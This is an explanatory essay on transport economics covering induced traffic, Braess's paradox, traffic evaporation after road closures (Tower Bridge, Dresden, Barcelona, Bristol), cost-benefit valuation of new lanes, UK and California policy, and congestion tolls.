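The example of 10,000 commuters also differs from most American cities in who takes the space that a former driver leaves. In the example, everyone who isn't driving is on the train, and a faster train keeps them there. In most American cities, the next driver is more likely to be someone who had been staying at home, using another road or travelling at another time, and a better bus service gives that person no reason to keep doing so.

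The two also measure different things. Mogridge was concerned with rush-hour journeys into a crowded centre, and Duranton and Turner with all interstate traffic in a metropolitan area, at all hours. Mogridge's remedy can make rush-hour journeys faster on an unchanged road only if fewer cars use it at that hour. But a reduction on a few roads into the centre could easily be too small to show up in the area's total.

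New metros seem to reduce car traffic only modestly. Clément cites surveys made soon after the Lyon and Marseille metros opened, in which only 11.5 per cent of passengers in Lyon and 16 per cent in Marseille had switched from cars. Most had switched from buses. The shift from cars removed about 1 per cent of car trips across each urban area and perhaps 5 or 6 per cent on routes parallel to the metro.

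Dublin had a larger change without building a railway. Wood reports that the city introduced twelve bus corridors from 1997, most of them simple bus lanes, and that by 2004 peak-hour car traffic in the centre had fallen by 21 per cent while bus passengers had increased by 49 per cent. Buses were faster than cars on most of the corridors. The bus lanes also took space from cars, so better buses may explain only part of the fall in car traffic.

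### Braess's paradox: slower journeys with the same number of cars

A new road can also slow everyone down even if it attracts no extra traffic. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968. The usual illustration has a start, an end, and two towns, A and B, on separate routes between them.

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from the start to the end. The route through A begins with a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, followed by a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers divide evenly between the routes, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes.

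The city then opens a link between A and B so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first person to try this needs only about 40 minutes, and others soon follow. Even when all 4,000 drivers use the narrow roads, each narrow road takes 40 minutes, still less than the 45 minutes on a wide road. So everyone drives from the start to A, across to B and on to the end, and every trip takes 80 minutes.

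No single driver can save time by switching to an old route, because either one would now take 85 minutes. Each of the 4,000 drivers would save 15 minutes if they all agreed to ignore the new link, but each would then be tempted to use it.

The result depends on the amount of traffic:

| Drivers | Trip without the link | Trip with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4,000 | 65 minutes | 80 minutes |
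| 6,000 | 75 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 10,000 | 95 minutes | 95 minutes |

The link makes journeys slower only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. With fewer drivers it helps, and with more nobody uses it. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (Moreira and Zverovich, 2026) notes that Pas and Principio found such a middle range for networks of this kind in 1997.

Lassarre, Schadschneider and Tordeux describe the Downs–Thomson paradox as related to Braess's. In both, travellers choose what is quickest for themselves and ignore the delay they cause others. Unlike Braess's paradox, the Downs–Thomson paradox involves more cars on the road and depends on a public transport service that gets worse when it loses passengers. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) compares journey times before and after a new road for the same number of cars. It mentions the fundamental law,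 in which more roads bring more users, as a separate idea. Higher traffic counts after a road opens are therefore not evidence of Braess's paradox.

Researchers disagree about how common the paradox is. Duranton and Turner set it aside as a pathological case. Moreira and Zverovich studied the four-place network with its roads ranked from motorways down to local streets, and estimated that the paradox was generally very unlikely. In one case, they assigned the roads to ten ranks at random and assumed that each step down added 10 per cent to the time needed to drive a road when it is empty. At most 1.1 per cent of such networks would allow the paradox at some level of traffic.

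They also cite a 2006 proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that in large random networks, removing some set of roads would very likely speed up everyone's journey at some level of traffic. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict. The proof allows a free choice of traffic level and of which roads to remove, from an enormous number of possible sets, while a planner usually has one proposed road and the traffic the city already has.

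The best-known early example comes from Stuttgart. According to Moreira and Zverovich, Murchland reported in 1970 that major road investments in the city centre had failed to bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street to traffic. Braess's paradox would produce this result, although some drivers may also have travelled less because of the closure.

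## Does traffic disappear when road space is taken away?

If people drive more when a road gets faster, some of them should drive less when a city narrows or closes it. Researchers call this effect "disappearing traffic" or "traffic evaporation", and looking for it is another way to test the idea of induced demand. Some closures, such as those caused by a bridge collapse, also make cause and effect easier to separate than new roads do, because nobody chooses where they happen.

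### The 1998 review

Even after British officials accepted that new roads induce traffic, many planners assumed that cars from a closed street would all move to neighbouring streets. Fear of the resulting jams stopped many plans for bus lanes and pedestrian streets. In 1997 London Transport and the government commissioned a study of what had happened to traffic where road space had been taken away.

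Sally Cairns, Carmen Hass-Klau and Phil Goodwin looked for every case in which drivers had lost road space, whether to a pedestrian zone, a bus lane, bridge repairs or an earthquake. They gathered evidence from about 100 places, about 60 of which had enough detail to analyse. Their paper *Evidence on the Effects of Road Capacity Reduction on Traffic Levels* reports that traffic on the affected roads fell by 41 per cent on average. Less than half of the lost traffic reappeared on other roads or at other times, so the mean net fall was 25 per cent and the median 14 per cent.

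In *Disappearing traffic* (2002), Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin added twelve British case studies and found smaller falls in traffic, with a mean of 21.9 per cent and a median of 10.6 per cent. Traffic fell in 51 of their 63 results, rose in 11 and did not change in one.

These percentages are easy to misread, because they compare the change across the whole counted area with the traffic that used to use the altered road:

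net change = (change on the altered road + change on surrounding roads) ÷ earlier traffic on the altered road

Tower Bridge in London was carrying 44,242 vehicles before it closed in 1993. A month later, the alternative routes had gained only 8,737. The net fall was therefore 35,505 vehicles, or 80 per cent of the bridge's earlier traffic, although total traffic across all the counted bridges fell by only 24 per cent. When a Munich bridge carrying 32,000 vehicles closed in 1988, the alternative routes gained the same number, so no traffic disappeared.

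A few extreme results pull the mean well above the median. The largest is a fall of 147 per cent in Nuremberg, which closed the last main route through its centre in 1988. The figure exceeds 100 per cent because traffic on the surrounding streets also fell over the next five years, and the formula expresses the total fall as a percentage of the traffic that had used the closed route. Nuremberg had been pedestrianising its centre for two decades, so the closure alone can't account for the whole fall. Traffic at the outer edge of the city kept growing, by a little under 2 per cent a year.

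The sample has other weaknesses. Some places supply several results, including three from one London road, the A13, on three days in June 1996. For many town centres, researchers counted only the vehicles entering the centre, so a driver who started going round the centre instead of through it would count as having disappeared. Cairns and colleagues also acknowledge that only the better-planned schemes are likely to have gone ahead.

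Transport professionals who were asked for their own estimates gave an average of 11 per cent for a general scheme, almost the same as the median. This is weak confirmation, since those asked included buyers of the original report. Goodwin (2016), in *Disappearing Traffic*, found neither a later review on the same scale nor a substantial rebuttal.

### Does the effect last?

Where they could, Cairns and colleagues recorded an early and a later result for the same place. The table gives the net change in traffic as a share of what the road carried before it was altered.

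| Place | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg, closed central route | −86% (1 year) | −147% (5 years) |
| Partingdale Lane, London | −30% (3 months) | −76% (6 months) |
| M4 bus lane, London | +2% (2 months) | −3% (1 year) |
| Princes Street, Edinburgh | −3% (3 months) | 0% (1 year) |
| Orpington High Street, London | −53% (3 months) | +1% (1 year) |
| Leeds, lane for shared cars | −11% (1 month) | +26% (13 months) |

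After road space was taken away, drivers in some places continued to adapt, while in others traffic gradually returned. Goodwin and colleagues point out that the returning drivers need not be the original ones. Rising incomes and car ownership would have added roughly 1 to 4 per cent a year to traffic in many places anyway, and the longer a study lasts, the more this growth hides the effect of removing road space.

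Background changes in traffic can also outweigh a small effect, especially when the counted area is large. London's Rotherhithe Tunnel carried 40,000 vehicles before it closed in 1998, and the alternative routes carried about 245,000. If traffic on those routes varied by 2 per cent, the result would move by 12 percentage points, more than the median fall in the review. A single result of 5 or 10 per cent therefore means little. The 51 falls out of 63 are harder to dismiss, because traffic was generally growing at the time.

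### A bridge collapse in Dresden

The Carola Bridge, one of the main Elbe crossings in central Dresden, collapsed early on 11 September 2024. It had carried 30,000 to 32,000 motor vehicles a day. In *How did the Urban Network Flow Adapt to the Collapse*, Ijaradar, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the city's traffic sensors to compare traffic in the three weeks before the collapse with traffic in the three weeks after.

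| Where the traffic went | Vehicles a day |
|---|---|
| Albert Bridge | +14,184 |
| Marien Bridge | +6,051 |
| Waldschlößchen Bridge | +2,054 |
| Flügelweg Bridge | +1,635 |
| Not found on these bridges | about 8,000 |

About a quarter of the old bridge's traffic was missing, or a fifth if the true daily figure was 30,000. The rest kept the remaining crossings busy for much longer. On the Marien Bridge and the roads leading to it, already close to their limit, the afternoon peak lasted up to 250 minutes longer. Widening a bottleneck has the opposite effect and shortens the rush.

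Some of the missing drivers probably switched to public transport. Use of the park-and-ride site at Kaditz, where parking is free for people who continue by public transport, rose by 188 per cent, and at another site it doubled. Others may have crossed the river on the A4 motorway bridge, which the sensors did not cover. About 3,500 more vehicles a day entered the city at one motorway junction. The counts could also understate the number of missing drivers, because the collapse cut two tram lines and some tram passengers may have begun to drive.

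Three weeks is too short to show where traffic settled. According to Landeshauptstadt Dresden's *Verkehrszählungen in Dresden* (2025), the city's answer to a councillor, traffic near the bridge fluctuated so much that the city published no averages for the second half of 2024.

### Narrower streets in Barcelona

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Barcelona took at least one lane from each of eleven central streets, mostly to make room for bicycles, buses and wider pavements. *Exploring traffic evaporation* (Nello-Deakin, 2022) compared traffic in the second half of 2019 with the second half of 2021. The pandemic had reduced driving everywhere, so the useful figure is how much traffic on these streets changed relative to the rest of the city.

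| Streets | Change in average traffic | Relative to the rest of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed streets | −23.8% | −14.8% |
| Parallel streets next to them | −8.3% | +0.7% |
| Other streets within 500 metres | −9.5% | −0.4% |
| Rest of the city | −9.1% | – |

If the missing cars had moved to neighbouring streets, traffic there should have risen noticeably more than in the rest of the city, but on average it did not. Results varied between streets. The median parallel street gained 3.9 per cent, and individual counters on the narrowed streets recorded changes ranging from a fall of 36 per cent to a rise of 22 per cent. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Barcelona traffic limits fall short of EU air quality rules* puts more weight on displacement, reporting that nitrogen oxides rise or fall by up to 17 per cent on particular streets as drivers change their routes.

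Nello-Deakin suggests that fears of congestion after such schemes may often be unfounded. But the study did not measure speeds, and if a street loses a third of its lanes and 15 per cent of its traffic, each remaining lane carries about 27 per cent more vehicles. Most of the schemes were also less than two years old, and the pandemic may have changed commuting to the centre more than commuting elsewhere.

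### Room on other roads

Much of the variation between places probably depends on whether displaced drivers can use other roads or travel at other times. Goodwin and colleagues write that traffic disappears "only to the extent that it needs to do so", and they distinguish three cases. In the first, better traffic management or more closely packed cars make up for the lost space. In the second, other roads or other hours have room. They would expect many trips to disappear only in the third case, where neither is true.

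For *Does Traffic Really Disappear When Roads are Closed?*, Melia and Calvert (2021) surveyed residents of Taunton, England, after the council pedestrianised one small street in the town centre. Of the 147 people who described their response, 144 still drove to the same places and took a different route home. The detour added 0.4 to 0.8 miles, so the closure probably increased the total distance driven.

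In the other closure, a climate protest blocked Bristol Bridge, the only direct route for through traffic across the centre of Bristol, for five weekdays in July 2019. Melia and Calvert compared four of those days with the same days in the weeks before and after. Traffic fell by 6.8 per cent in the centre and 2.3 per cent in the outer areas, while journeys took 11.1 and 2.9 per cent longer respectively. The fall in the outer areas matters most, because traffic there should have risen if drivers had only switched to outer routes. But people knew about the protest in advance, and some may have put off trips until the following week, which would have raised traffic in one of the comparison weeks and exaggerated the fall.

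Melia (2021), in *Can road closure schemes really make traffic ‘disappear’?*, concludes that the closures that cause the least disruption are likely to displace the most traffic and remove the least, so a city that wants less traffic has to choose closures that disrupt drivers more.

The question can be hard to settle even with a lot of data, as in Paris. After the city pedestrianised a riverside road in 2016, a commission set up by the surrounding region found worse traffic conditions and no evidence of disappearing traffic. Melia and Calvert disagree with part of the commission's interpretation. Traffic across Paris fell by 3 per cent, though this continued an existing trend, and it also fell on the orbital motorway as congestion there increased. They regard the fall on the motorway as consistent with drivers giving up when other routes are full, but it could also be the same drivers sitting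 in a longer jam, which lowers the count.

### Is losing a road the reverse of gaining one?

In the simple model of cost and demand, adding and removing road capacity have nearly equal and opposite effects on traffic. With the values used earlier for a busy road, adding 10 per cent to capacity raises traffic by 7.9 per cent, and removing 10 per cent lowers it by 8.1 per cent. The removal also raises the cost of a trip from £8 to £8.34.

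People may be slower to give up driving than to take it up, because they have already bought cars and chosen homes and jobs that depend on the road. Goodwin and colleagues therefore don't expect exact symmetry between the effects of adding and removing road space, especially in the short run. They estimate that a full response takes five to ten years, with most of the change in the first one to three. The response can begin quickly because a road's users are always changing, and newcomers have no old habit to break. In a typical survey after a closure, more than 30 per cent of the drivers were not in the survey before it.

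*Long-term evidence on induced traffic* (Bucsky and Juhász, 2022) offers the best direct comparison. It covers 55 years of traffic on Budapest's bridges and found that added capacity induced traffic and reduced capacity lowered it. Nello-Deakin puts the fall in Budapest at about 4 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in a study of a tunnel in Oslo.

The Tasman Bridge in Hobart, Australia, collapsed in 1975, and 14 months later 61 per cent of its traffic had disappeared. Five months after the repaired bridge opened, traffic was still down 14 per cent. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco, the reduction was 7.5 per cent once the road was fully restored. Both figures for the restored roads are inferences rather than traffic counts, and researchers based the San Francisco one on the number of new rail passengers who kept taking the train. The figures suggest that some people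 keep the habits they form during a closure, so restoring capacity does not immediately undo the effect of losing it.

The size of the effect is harder to compare with the elasticities for new roads. If a closed road had carried as much traffic per lane as the roads around it, an elasticity of one would mean that all of its traffic disappeared from the area. The median fall of 10.6 per cent implies an elasticity of only about 0.1 if the road closed completely, or 0.2 if it lost half its lanes, and accounting for detours would lower these figures further. Closures therefore support the partial claim, that traffic responds to capacity to some degree, but offer little support for the proportional one. They don't refute the proportional claim, because it concerns the long run on busy roads, and many of these counts come from the first year or from places with spare capacity.

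### The people who stopped driving

Vehicle counts can't show whether someone has switched to the bus or stopped visiting a relative. Goodwin and colleagues found reports of drivers switching to other modes of transport, sharing cars, combining errands, going somewhere closer and giving up trips. No single study recorded all these responses, and the review does not report how common each was.

Some evidence suggests that many people still travel. After Oxford restricted traffic in its centre in 1999, about 700 to 800 fewer people a day arrived by car and parked, while about 2,000 more came by bus. Melia and Calvert cite a study of a road removal in Seoul that found a significant shift from driving to public transport, especially near the removed road. In Taunton, six of the 147 drivers had begun walking to some places, five had stopped driving to some places, and three drove to some places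 less often, though these groups may overlap.

Some people keep driving and have a worse journey. Bristol24/7 reports that during a recent trial in east Bristol, traffic fell on most streets inside the scheme, but weekday traffic on one lane rose by 288 per cent and car journeys on several routes took longer.

Melia wrote in 2021 that researchers still did not really know what happens to the people who used to drive along a closed road, but economic reasoning puts a limit on their loss. If a trip is worth £9 to someone and the closure raises its cost from £8 to £10, that person stays at home and loses the £1 net benefit the trip used to give them. Continuing to drive would have left them £2 worse off than before. Assuming in a forecast that everyone keeps driving therefore overstates the harm, but counting only the quieter streets omits the £1 loss.

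## If a new road fills up, was it worth building?

The main objection to using induced demand as an argument against road building is that people who start driving when a road is widened must gain something, or they would have stayed at home. If people who stop driving when a road closes count as losing something, then the new drivers' gain counts too. Few people would call a new railway a failure because its trains were full, and a full road likewise carries people who chose to use it.

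### The case for a full road

Robert Cervero made the objection in ACCESS Magazine in 2003, when campaigners all over the United States were using research on induced demand to fight road schemes. One lawsuit had held up the San Francisco Bay Area's entire five-year transport programme. Cervero accepted that new traffic reduces the time a road saves. But he argued that a sound decision compares all the costs and benefits over the road's life, and that the research on induced demand left out benefits such as higher productivity and the chance for people to live in a suburb if they want to.

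Cervero also thought that researchers were blaming roads for traffic that would have come anyway. In 24 Californian freeway expansions between 1980 and 1994, about 80 per cent of the new capacity filled within six to eight years. Cervero attributed half of that increase to rising population and income and half to the expansions themselves, which therefore filled 40 per cent of the new capacity. These figures cover only the widened corridors, so they leave out the driving that Manville expects a widening to induce on other roads. The objection doesn't depend on the induced share being low, because even a small saving can be worth having if enough people get it cheaply.

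Krol (2019), a market-oriented critic, accepts in *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion?* that induced travel is large and that widening highways is generally an inefficient way to save time. But Krol still counts better access as a benefit and says that rapidly growing cities clearly need more roads. Tolls would help show where to build them, because if drivers will pay a lot to use a road, another lane there may be worth its cost.

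Campaigners against road building often treat a full road as proof of waste. *Demystifying Induced Travel Demand* (2024), a guide from the German development agency GIZ, describes their suspicion that a city that widens its roads ends up just as congested and has less money. Ramirez (2026) goes further in *Everyone hates congestion. So why do we keep making it worse?*, saying that decades of added lanes have only made congestion worse, but Krol's figures don't show this. Between 1996 and 2016, the lane-miles of major urban roads in the United States grew by 35.5 per cent and the traffic on them by 45.1 per cent, so the average lane became about 7 per cent busier. If the new lanes had only drawn traffic in proportion to their length, traffic per lane would have stayed the same, so that effect doesn't explain the increase.

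### Would the same argument condemn new homes?

In 2026 the dispute spread to housing. *Road space, living space, and induced demand* (Nakhleh, 2026) recounts an online argument on the subject. Joe Weisenthal, a host of the podcast *Odd Lots*, started it by saying that anyone who thinks new lanes leave traffic unchanged should, to be consistent, think that new homes leave housing costs unchanged. Sam Deutsch, who writes about cities, replied that homes and roads behave differently, mainly because roads are free to use.

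Deutsch's reply is right, even in the case that seems to favour Weisenthal. Suppose so many people want to live in a city that 100 new flats fill at once and rents stay at £1,000 a month. If each flat costs £700 a month to build and maintain, it still creates £300 of value a month, which goes to the owner. Now suppose 100 new trips fill a new lane and every trip still takes 30 minutes. Each new driver spends 30 minutes on a trip that is worth exactly that much time to them, and nobody receives the time they give up. New homes can therefore be worthwhile even if rents don't fall, but a new lane gives drivers nothing if trips take as long as before.

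Nakhleh adds that housing and traffic are parts of one system. Rules such as minimum lot sizes and height limits keep homes scarce near jobs, so people move further out and drive to work. If so, building more homes near workplaces would take some traffic off the roads.

### The rule of a half

Economists usually measure what drivers gain from a road with the *rule of a half*. Someone who was already driving gains the full reduction in the cost of the trip. A new driver gains less, because the trip was not worth making at the old cost. If a trip falls from £8 to £7.70, a new driver who values it at £7.99 gains 29p and one who values it at £7.71 gains 1p. When new drivers are spread evenly between these extremes, they gain half the reduction on average:

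gain = ½ × (trips before + trips after) × (cost before − cost after)

Suppose 100 trips each cost 30 minutes, with all costs expressed as time, and the road's capacity grows by 10 per cent. With the values used earlier for a busy road, drivers make 7.9 more trips and the cost of each trip falls by 3.7 per cent, or 1.12 minutes. Drivers gain about 112 minutes in total on the existing trips and about 4 on the new ones, or roughly 117 when the unrounded figures are added. If the forecast assumed fixed traffic, the predicted gain would be 5.21 minutes on each of the 100 trips, or about 521 minutes.

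So the road's defenders are right that it is useful to drivers even though it has largely refilled. But they have in mind the people who chose to use the new space, and those people receive only about 4 of the 117 minutes. Nearly all the benefit goes to people who were already driving.

The rule works best for small changes. A first bridge to an island has no existing drivers, and its new users may value their trips far more than the rule suggests.

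Total driving time is a poor measure of benefit. In the example it rises from 3,000 minutes to about 3,117, although every driver is better off. (The rise matches the gain only because of the numbers chosen.)

### Subtracting the harm to other people

Critics of road building reply that drivers decide whether a trip is worthwhile for themselves, without counting the delay, pollution and danger it causes other people. An extra trip can therefore do more harm than good.

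The 117 minutes already account for part of that harm, the delay on the widened road itself, but not for the delay that new drivers cause on other roads or for their exhaust, noise and crashes. At £12 an hour, the 117 minutes are worth about £23. If each new trip does £1 of further harm, or five minutes' worth, the benefit falls to about 77 minutes, and at about £3 a trip it disappears.

The table repeats the calculation for demand that responds less or more strongly to cost.

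| Response of demand to cost (e) | New trips | Drivers' gain | Harm per new trip that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed traffic) | 0 | 521 minutes | – |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 279 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 1 | 6.6 | 191 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 7.9 | 117 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 9.1 | 54 minutes | 6 minutes |
| No limit | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In a crowded city, new trips that begin or end on other busy streets could easily cause £3 of harm each, enough to cancel the gain. In the earlier example of a congested road, one more driver added £16 to everyone else's costs. Faster traffic may also reduce some of the harm, since figures cited by Duranton and Turner show that a car travelling at 48 kilometres an hour uses about 5 per cent less fuel than one travelling at 40. Any gain that remains still has to cover the cost of building the road.

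Cervero agreed that congestion and pollution are harmful, but disagreed that banning road building was the remedy. He argued that these problems come from charging too little for road use and from poor planning of the surrounding land, which a ban would not address.

### What another lane of American interstate is worth

In the 2009 working-paper version of their article, Duranton and Turner reject the idea that a high elasticity proves a road has little value. They then use the rule of a half to estimate what another lane-kilometre of interstate would be worth to drivers in each of 228 metropolitan areas.

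They valued time in a car at half the average wage, so the time needed to drive a kilometre was worth about 26 cents. By comparing cities, they estimated that 10 per cent more interstate cuts driving time per kilometre by about 0.6 per cent, or 11 seconds on a half-hour trip. They then multiplied the saving by the amount of traffic. The average interstate lane carried 9,361 vehicles a day in 2003, and other roads carried about three times as much traffic as the interstates. Where the data were inadequate, they chose assumptions that favoured the road, so the result is an upper limit.

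On average, a new lane-kilometre was worth at most $227,000 a year to drivers. It cost about $519,000 a year, of which $419,000 was the cost of capital (5 per cent of the construction cost) and the rest was maintenance. The benefit exceeded the cost in only five areas: West Palm Beach, Fort Myers, Providence, San Francisco and Colorado Springs. Chicago and Miami had some of the largest benefits, around $600,000 a year, but building a lane-kilometre cost about $12 million in areas with more than a million people, compared with $3.6 million in areas with fewer than 200,000.

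The calculation depends most on the estimated time saving, which Duranton and Turner trust less than their estimate of induced traffic. The time saving would have to be nearly twice as large for the average lane to pay for itself, and they consider that implausible.

They also left out everything except driving time and fuel. Counting pollution would make the result worse, while counting higher productivity or better access to land would improve it. In an example they credit to the economist Edward Glaeser, half of a city's people live in the centre and half in a suburb. The city then doubles the length of the highway to reach a second suburb, and a third of the people settle in each place. Total driving doubles, but everyone has 50 per cent more land. They also omitted the benefit to people who can travel at the hour they prefer once the rush gets shorter.

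Duranton and Turner's result is a case against adding lanes everywhere, but they don't conclude that governments should stop building roads. They think cheap improvements at bottlenecks may well be justified. Rush-hour traffic at the Caldecott Tunnel sped up by 27 miles an hour, which suggests how large the gain can be.

### Do highways create activity or move it?

Supporters of a road often expect it to bring jobs and businesses as well as faster journeys. According to *Roads Just Redistribute Growth* (Steins, 2003), Cervero's study of Californian freeways found that roads induce growth along their corridors, but that this growth is redistributed from elsewhere in the region. For example, a shopping centre that opens at a new junction might otherwise have opened across town.

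Studies of single places can't show whether a road created new business or moved it from elsewhere. Duranton and Turner cite Michaels (2008), who found large increases in retail earnings in rural American counties with an interstate, but some of those sales may have moved from shops in the next county.

The evidence on economic growth as a whole is no clearer. According to Melia's *Why Did UK Governments Cut Road Building in the 1990s*, a British government committee reported in 1999 that theory gave strong reasons to expect transport investment to raise growth, but that the direct evidence was "weak and disputed". Most of the later reviews Melia discusses found more positive effects than negative. One, from 2017, found signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results, and that the most precise estimates clustered around zero. Melia considers the question unresolved.

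Adding such benefits to time savings also risks counting the same thing twice. If houses near a junction become more expensive because the drive to work is quicker, the higher price largely reflects the time saved.

### Britain stops assuming fixed traffic

Until the 1990s, British officials normally valued a road scheme on the assumption that it would create no new traffic. They forecast traffic and then planned roads to carry it, an approach critics called "predict and provide". A 1989 government plan forecast that traffic would grow by 83 to 142 per cent by 2025 and proposed to more than double the national road programme. Phil Goodwin and colleagues replied in 1991 that even a programme of that size could not keep pace with the forecast growth.

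In 1994 the Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA) accepted that new roads induce traffic and warned that leaving out even a small amount of it can seriously overstate a scheme's value. In the table above, for example, less than 5 per cent more traffic cuts the drivers' gain from 521 minutes to 279.

Melia describes the report's language as technical and its advice as restrained. The Labour politician John Prescott had said three years before the report that Britain cannot build its way out of congestion, a line often attributed to the report itself. The government cut the road programme in its budgets of 1994 and 1996. Goodwin, who worked on the report, gives this kind of research much of the credit. Other scholars emphasise pressure on public spending and the protesters who occupied construction sites. After interviewing 32 people, including ministers, officials and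 campaigners, Melia concluded that changing transport conditions and public opinion had both mattered.

Even after the principle was accepted, estimates of the size of the effect differed. In 2013 the Highways Agency, which ran England's main roads, published modest estimates of the traffic its new roads had induced. Sloman and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data in 2017 and found much more. In 2018 the consultancy WSP and the research institute RAND Europe reviewed the newer evidence for the Department for Transport. They agreed with SACTRA that induced traffic is real and varies with circumstances, and they expected more of it in cities and on congested routes.

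Despite better evidence, the government planned in 2015 to almost triple its budget for building main roads by 2020–21, partly because the chancellor, George Osborne, believed the country needed better transport links to compete.

### California counts the driving itself

California's environmental law makes public agencies study the harm a project could do and reduce it where they can. For decades, agencies judged a project's effect on transport mainly by the delay it caused drivers. That measure favoured wider highways and counted against blocks of flats in busy districts. Under a law called SB 743, the state switched to measuring vehicle miles travelled. An agency that wants to widen a highway now has to offset the new driving it expects, for example by paying for projects that should reduce driving elsewhere.

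Agencies' early estimates of induced driving were often poor. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Freeway Expansion = Additional Driving* (2021) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, examined the environmental reviews of five highway expansions and concluded that all five had underestimated induced driving, including two that made no estimate of it. Nobody can observe induced driving directly, so "underestimated" here means that the reviews fell short of what research on other roads would predict.

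Critics of the NCST calculator, the usual tool for estimating induced travel, argue that its elasticity is wrong, especially for toll lanes, and that driving is not a harm in itself. They would rely more on travel models. Manville replies that those models tend to underestimate induced travel, and that modellers often compensate by adjusting the results afterwards, which leaves room for manipulation. Manville defends the calculator's elasticity even for toll lanes but agrees that the state is wrong to treat driving as pollution.

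Manville points out that if every extra mile of driving did more harm than good, the state should prefer two new lanes blocked by boulders to two lanes that people can use. A poor household that buys its first car adds to the total miles driven, although many of its trips may be worth far more than the harm they do. The rule also encourages agencies to offset added driving with light rail and affordable housing, though there is little evidence that light rail reduces driving, and market-rate homes near public transport probably reduce it more than affordable ones do. Manville is not arguing for wider freeways, and thinks that a better measure of harm would make them harder to approve and that the best policy would charge drivers for the harm directly.

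The state has kept the calculator and replaced its 2016–19 road and traffic data with data for 2022–24, as Caltrans' *Data Updates in the NCST California Induced Travel Calculator 2022-2024* describes. State guidance lists the calculator as one approach among several. The research that Caltrans commissioned on trucks, bottlenecks and smaller highways was due to finish on 30 November 2026.

In the same month, Californians voted on Proposition 45, which would have limited environmental reviews to 365 business days and lawsuits to 270 days. It covered most transport projects, along with housing, water and clean energy, according to the California Secretary of State's *Modifies Environmental Review for Certain Projects*. Streetsblog California's *Streetsblog Endorsement* (2026) opposed it, arguing that it would help highway expansions by limiting the study of alternatives. Defazio-Farrell (2026),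 in *Op/Ed*, replied that it would also speed up housing and public transport, including a planned rail line in San Diego. Voters rejected it by 55.7 to 44.3 per cent with about 76 per cent of votes counted, according to Reyes-Velarde (2026) in *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape*.

*Newsom Signs Bill to Better Align California Transportation Spending With Climate Goals* (Newton, 2026) reports that a month earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 1087, which ties transport spending more closely to regional climate plans. Rules on driving also affect housing. When the state exempted many urban housing projects from environmental review in 2025, it also added a fee based on vehicle miles, Voice of San Diego reports. Local business groups objected that the fee undermined the aim of making homes more affordable.

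Environmental groups have fought the widening of Interstate 80 between Davis and Sacramento for years, in court and through the review process. Jeanie Ward-Waller, a former Caltrans executive who has filed a whistleblower lawsuit, says the department removed her from her post after she questioned the legality of two projects on the same interstate (Newton, *Former Caltrans Executive's Whistleblower Lawsuit Puts Agency's Highway-Widening Culture on Trial*, December 2026). Former Caltrans leaders say her objections had nothing to do with her removal.

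## Can charging for road use keep new capacity from filling?

Cervero and Manville both favour charging drivers for the trouble they cause. Congestion pricing charges them for using a road when it is crowded, and the charge is meant to reflect the delay each driver causes everyone else. Pricing can keep traffic moving in a new lane once the lane has filled, but it won't keep the lane empty.

### Two roads to the same place

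In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou imagined two roads between the same places. Drivers spread out until both roads are equally troublesome, even if moving a few carts off one of them would greatly help everyone who stayed on it. Pigou proposed taxing drivers who used that road. The American economist Frank Knight replied in 1924 that the waste arises because nobody owns the road. He argued that a private owner of the better road would charge a toll, and that the most profitable toll would equal Pigou's tax.

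Suppose 3,000 people drive across a city every morning, each taking one of two roads. The good road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The poor road always takes 30 minutes. If neither road has a toll, drivers crowd onto the good road until it carries 2,000 cars and also takes 30 minutes, so it no longer saves anyone time.

A trip on the good road takes 30 minutes. This is the average cost, and it is all a driver considers when choosing the road. But one more car also delays each of the 2,000 others by a hundredth of a minute, or 20 minutes in total, so the marginal cost, meaning all the travel time that car adds, is 50 minutes. The driver could have taken the poor road, also in 30 minutes, without delaying anyone.

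With 1,000 cars on the good road, the drive takes 20 minutes and one more car adds a total of 10 minutes to the other drivers' trips, so an extra car adds 30 minutes to total travel time on either road. A toll worth 10 minutes, or £2 at £12 an hour, produces this split. People on the good road pay £2 and save £2 worth of time, and everyone else still takes 30 minutes. Drivers are no better or worse off, and the city collects £2,000 a morning, which equals the value of the time saved.

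The toll also changes what a wider road is worth. The table shows the result of widening the good road by a fifth.

| Good road | Cars | Journey time | Toll revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2,000 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| Free, widened | 2,400 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| Tolled | 1,000 | 20 minutes | £2,000 |
| Tolled, widened | 1,200 | 20 minutes | £2,400 |

Traffic on the good road grows by 20 per cent with or without the toll, so the new space fills either way. The widening achieves nothing without a toll, but with one it is worth £400 a morning, and the city should build it if it costs less than that.

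William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University, applied the argument to the time of day in 1969. In the earlier bottleneck, 6,000 drivers want to arrive by nine o'clock and 3,000 cars an hour can get through. A toll that rises towards nine, in step with the wait drivers would otherwise face, removes the queue. The same cars get through over the same two hours, but their drivers leave home later and pay a toll equal to the value of the time they used to spend waiting.

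Both examples assume that everyone values time equally and that the toll is exactly right. Real charges are much cruder.

### Tolled motorways in Europe

Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2020), in *Congestion in Highways When Tolls and Railroads Matter*, compared highways and traffic in 545 European cities in 1985, 1995 and 2005. Their preferred estimate of the elasticity of vehicle-kilometres travelled (VKT) with respect to lane-kilometres is 1.2 on average, but 1.9 in cities where no highway has a toll and 0.3 in cities where every highway has one. At those rates, 10 per cent more highway would raise average traffic per lane by 9 per cent in a city without tolls and lower it by 6 per cent in a fully tolled one.

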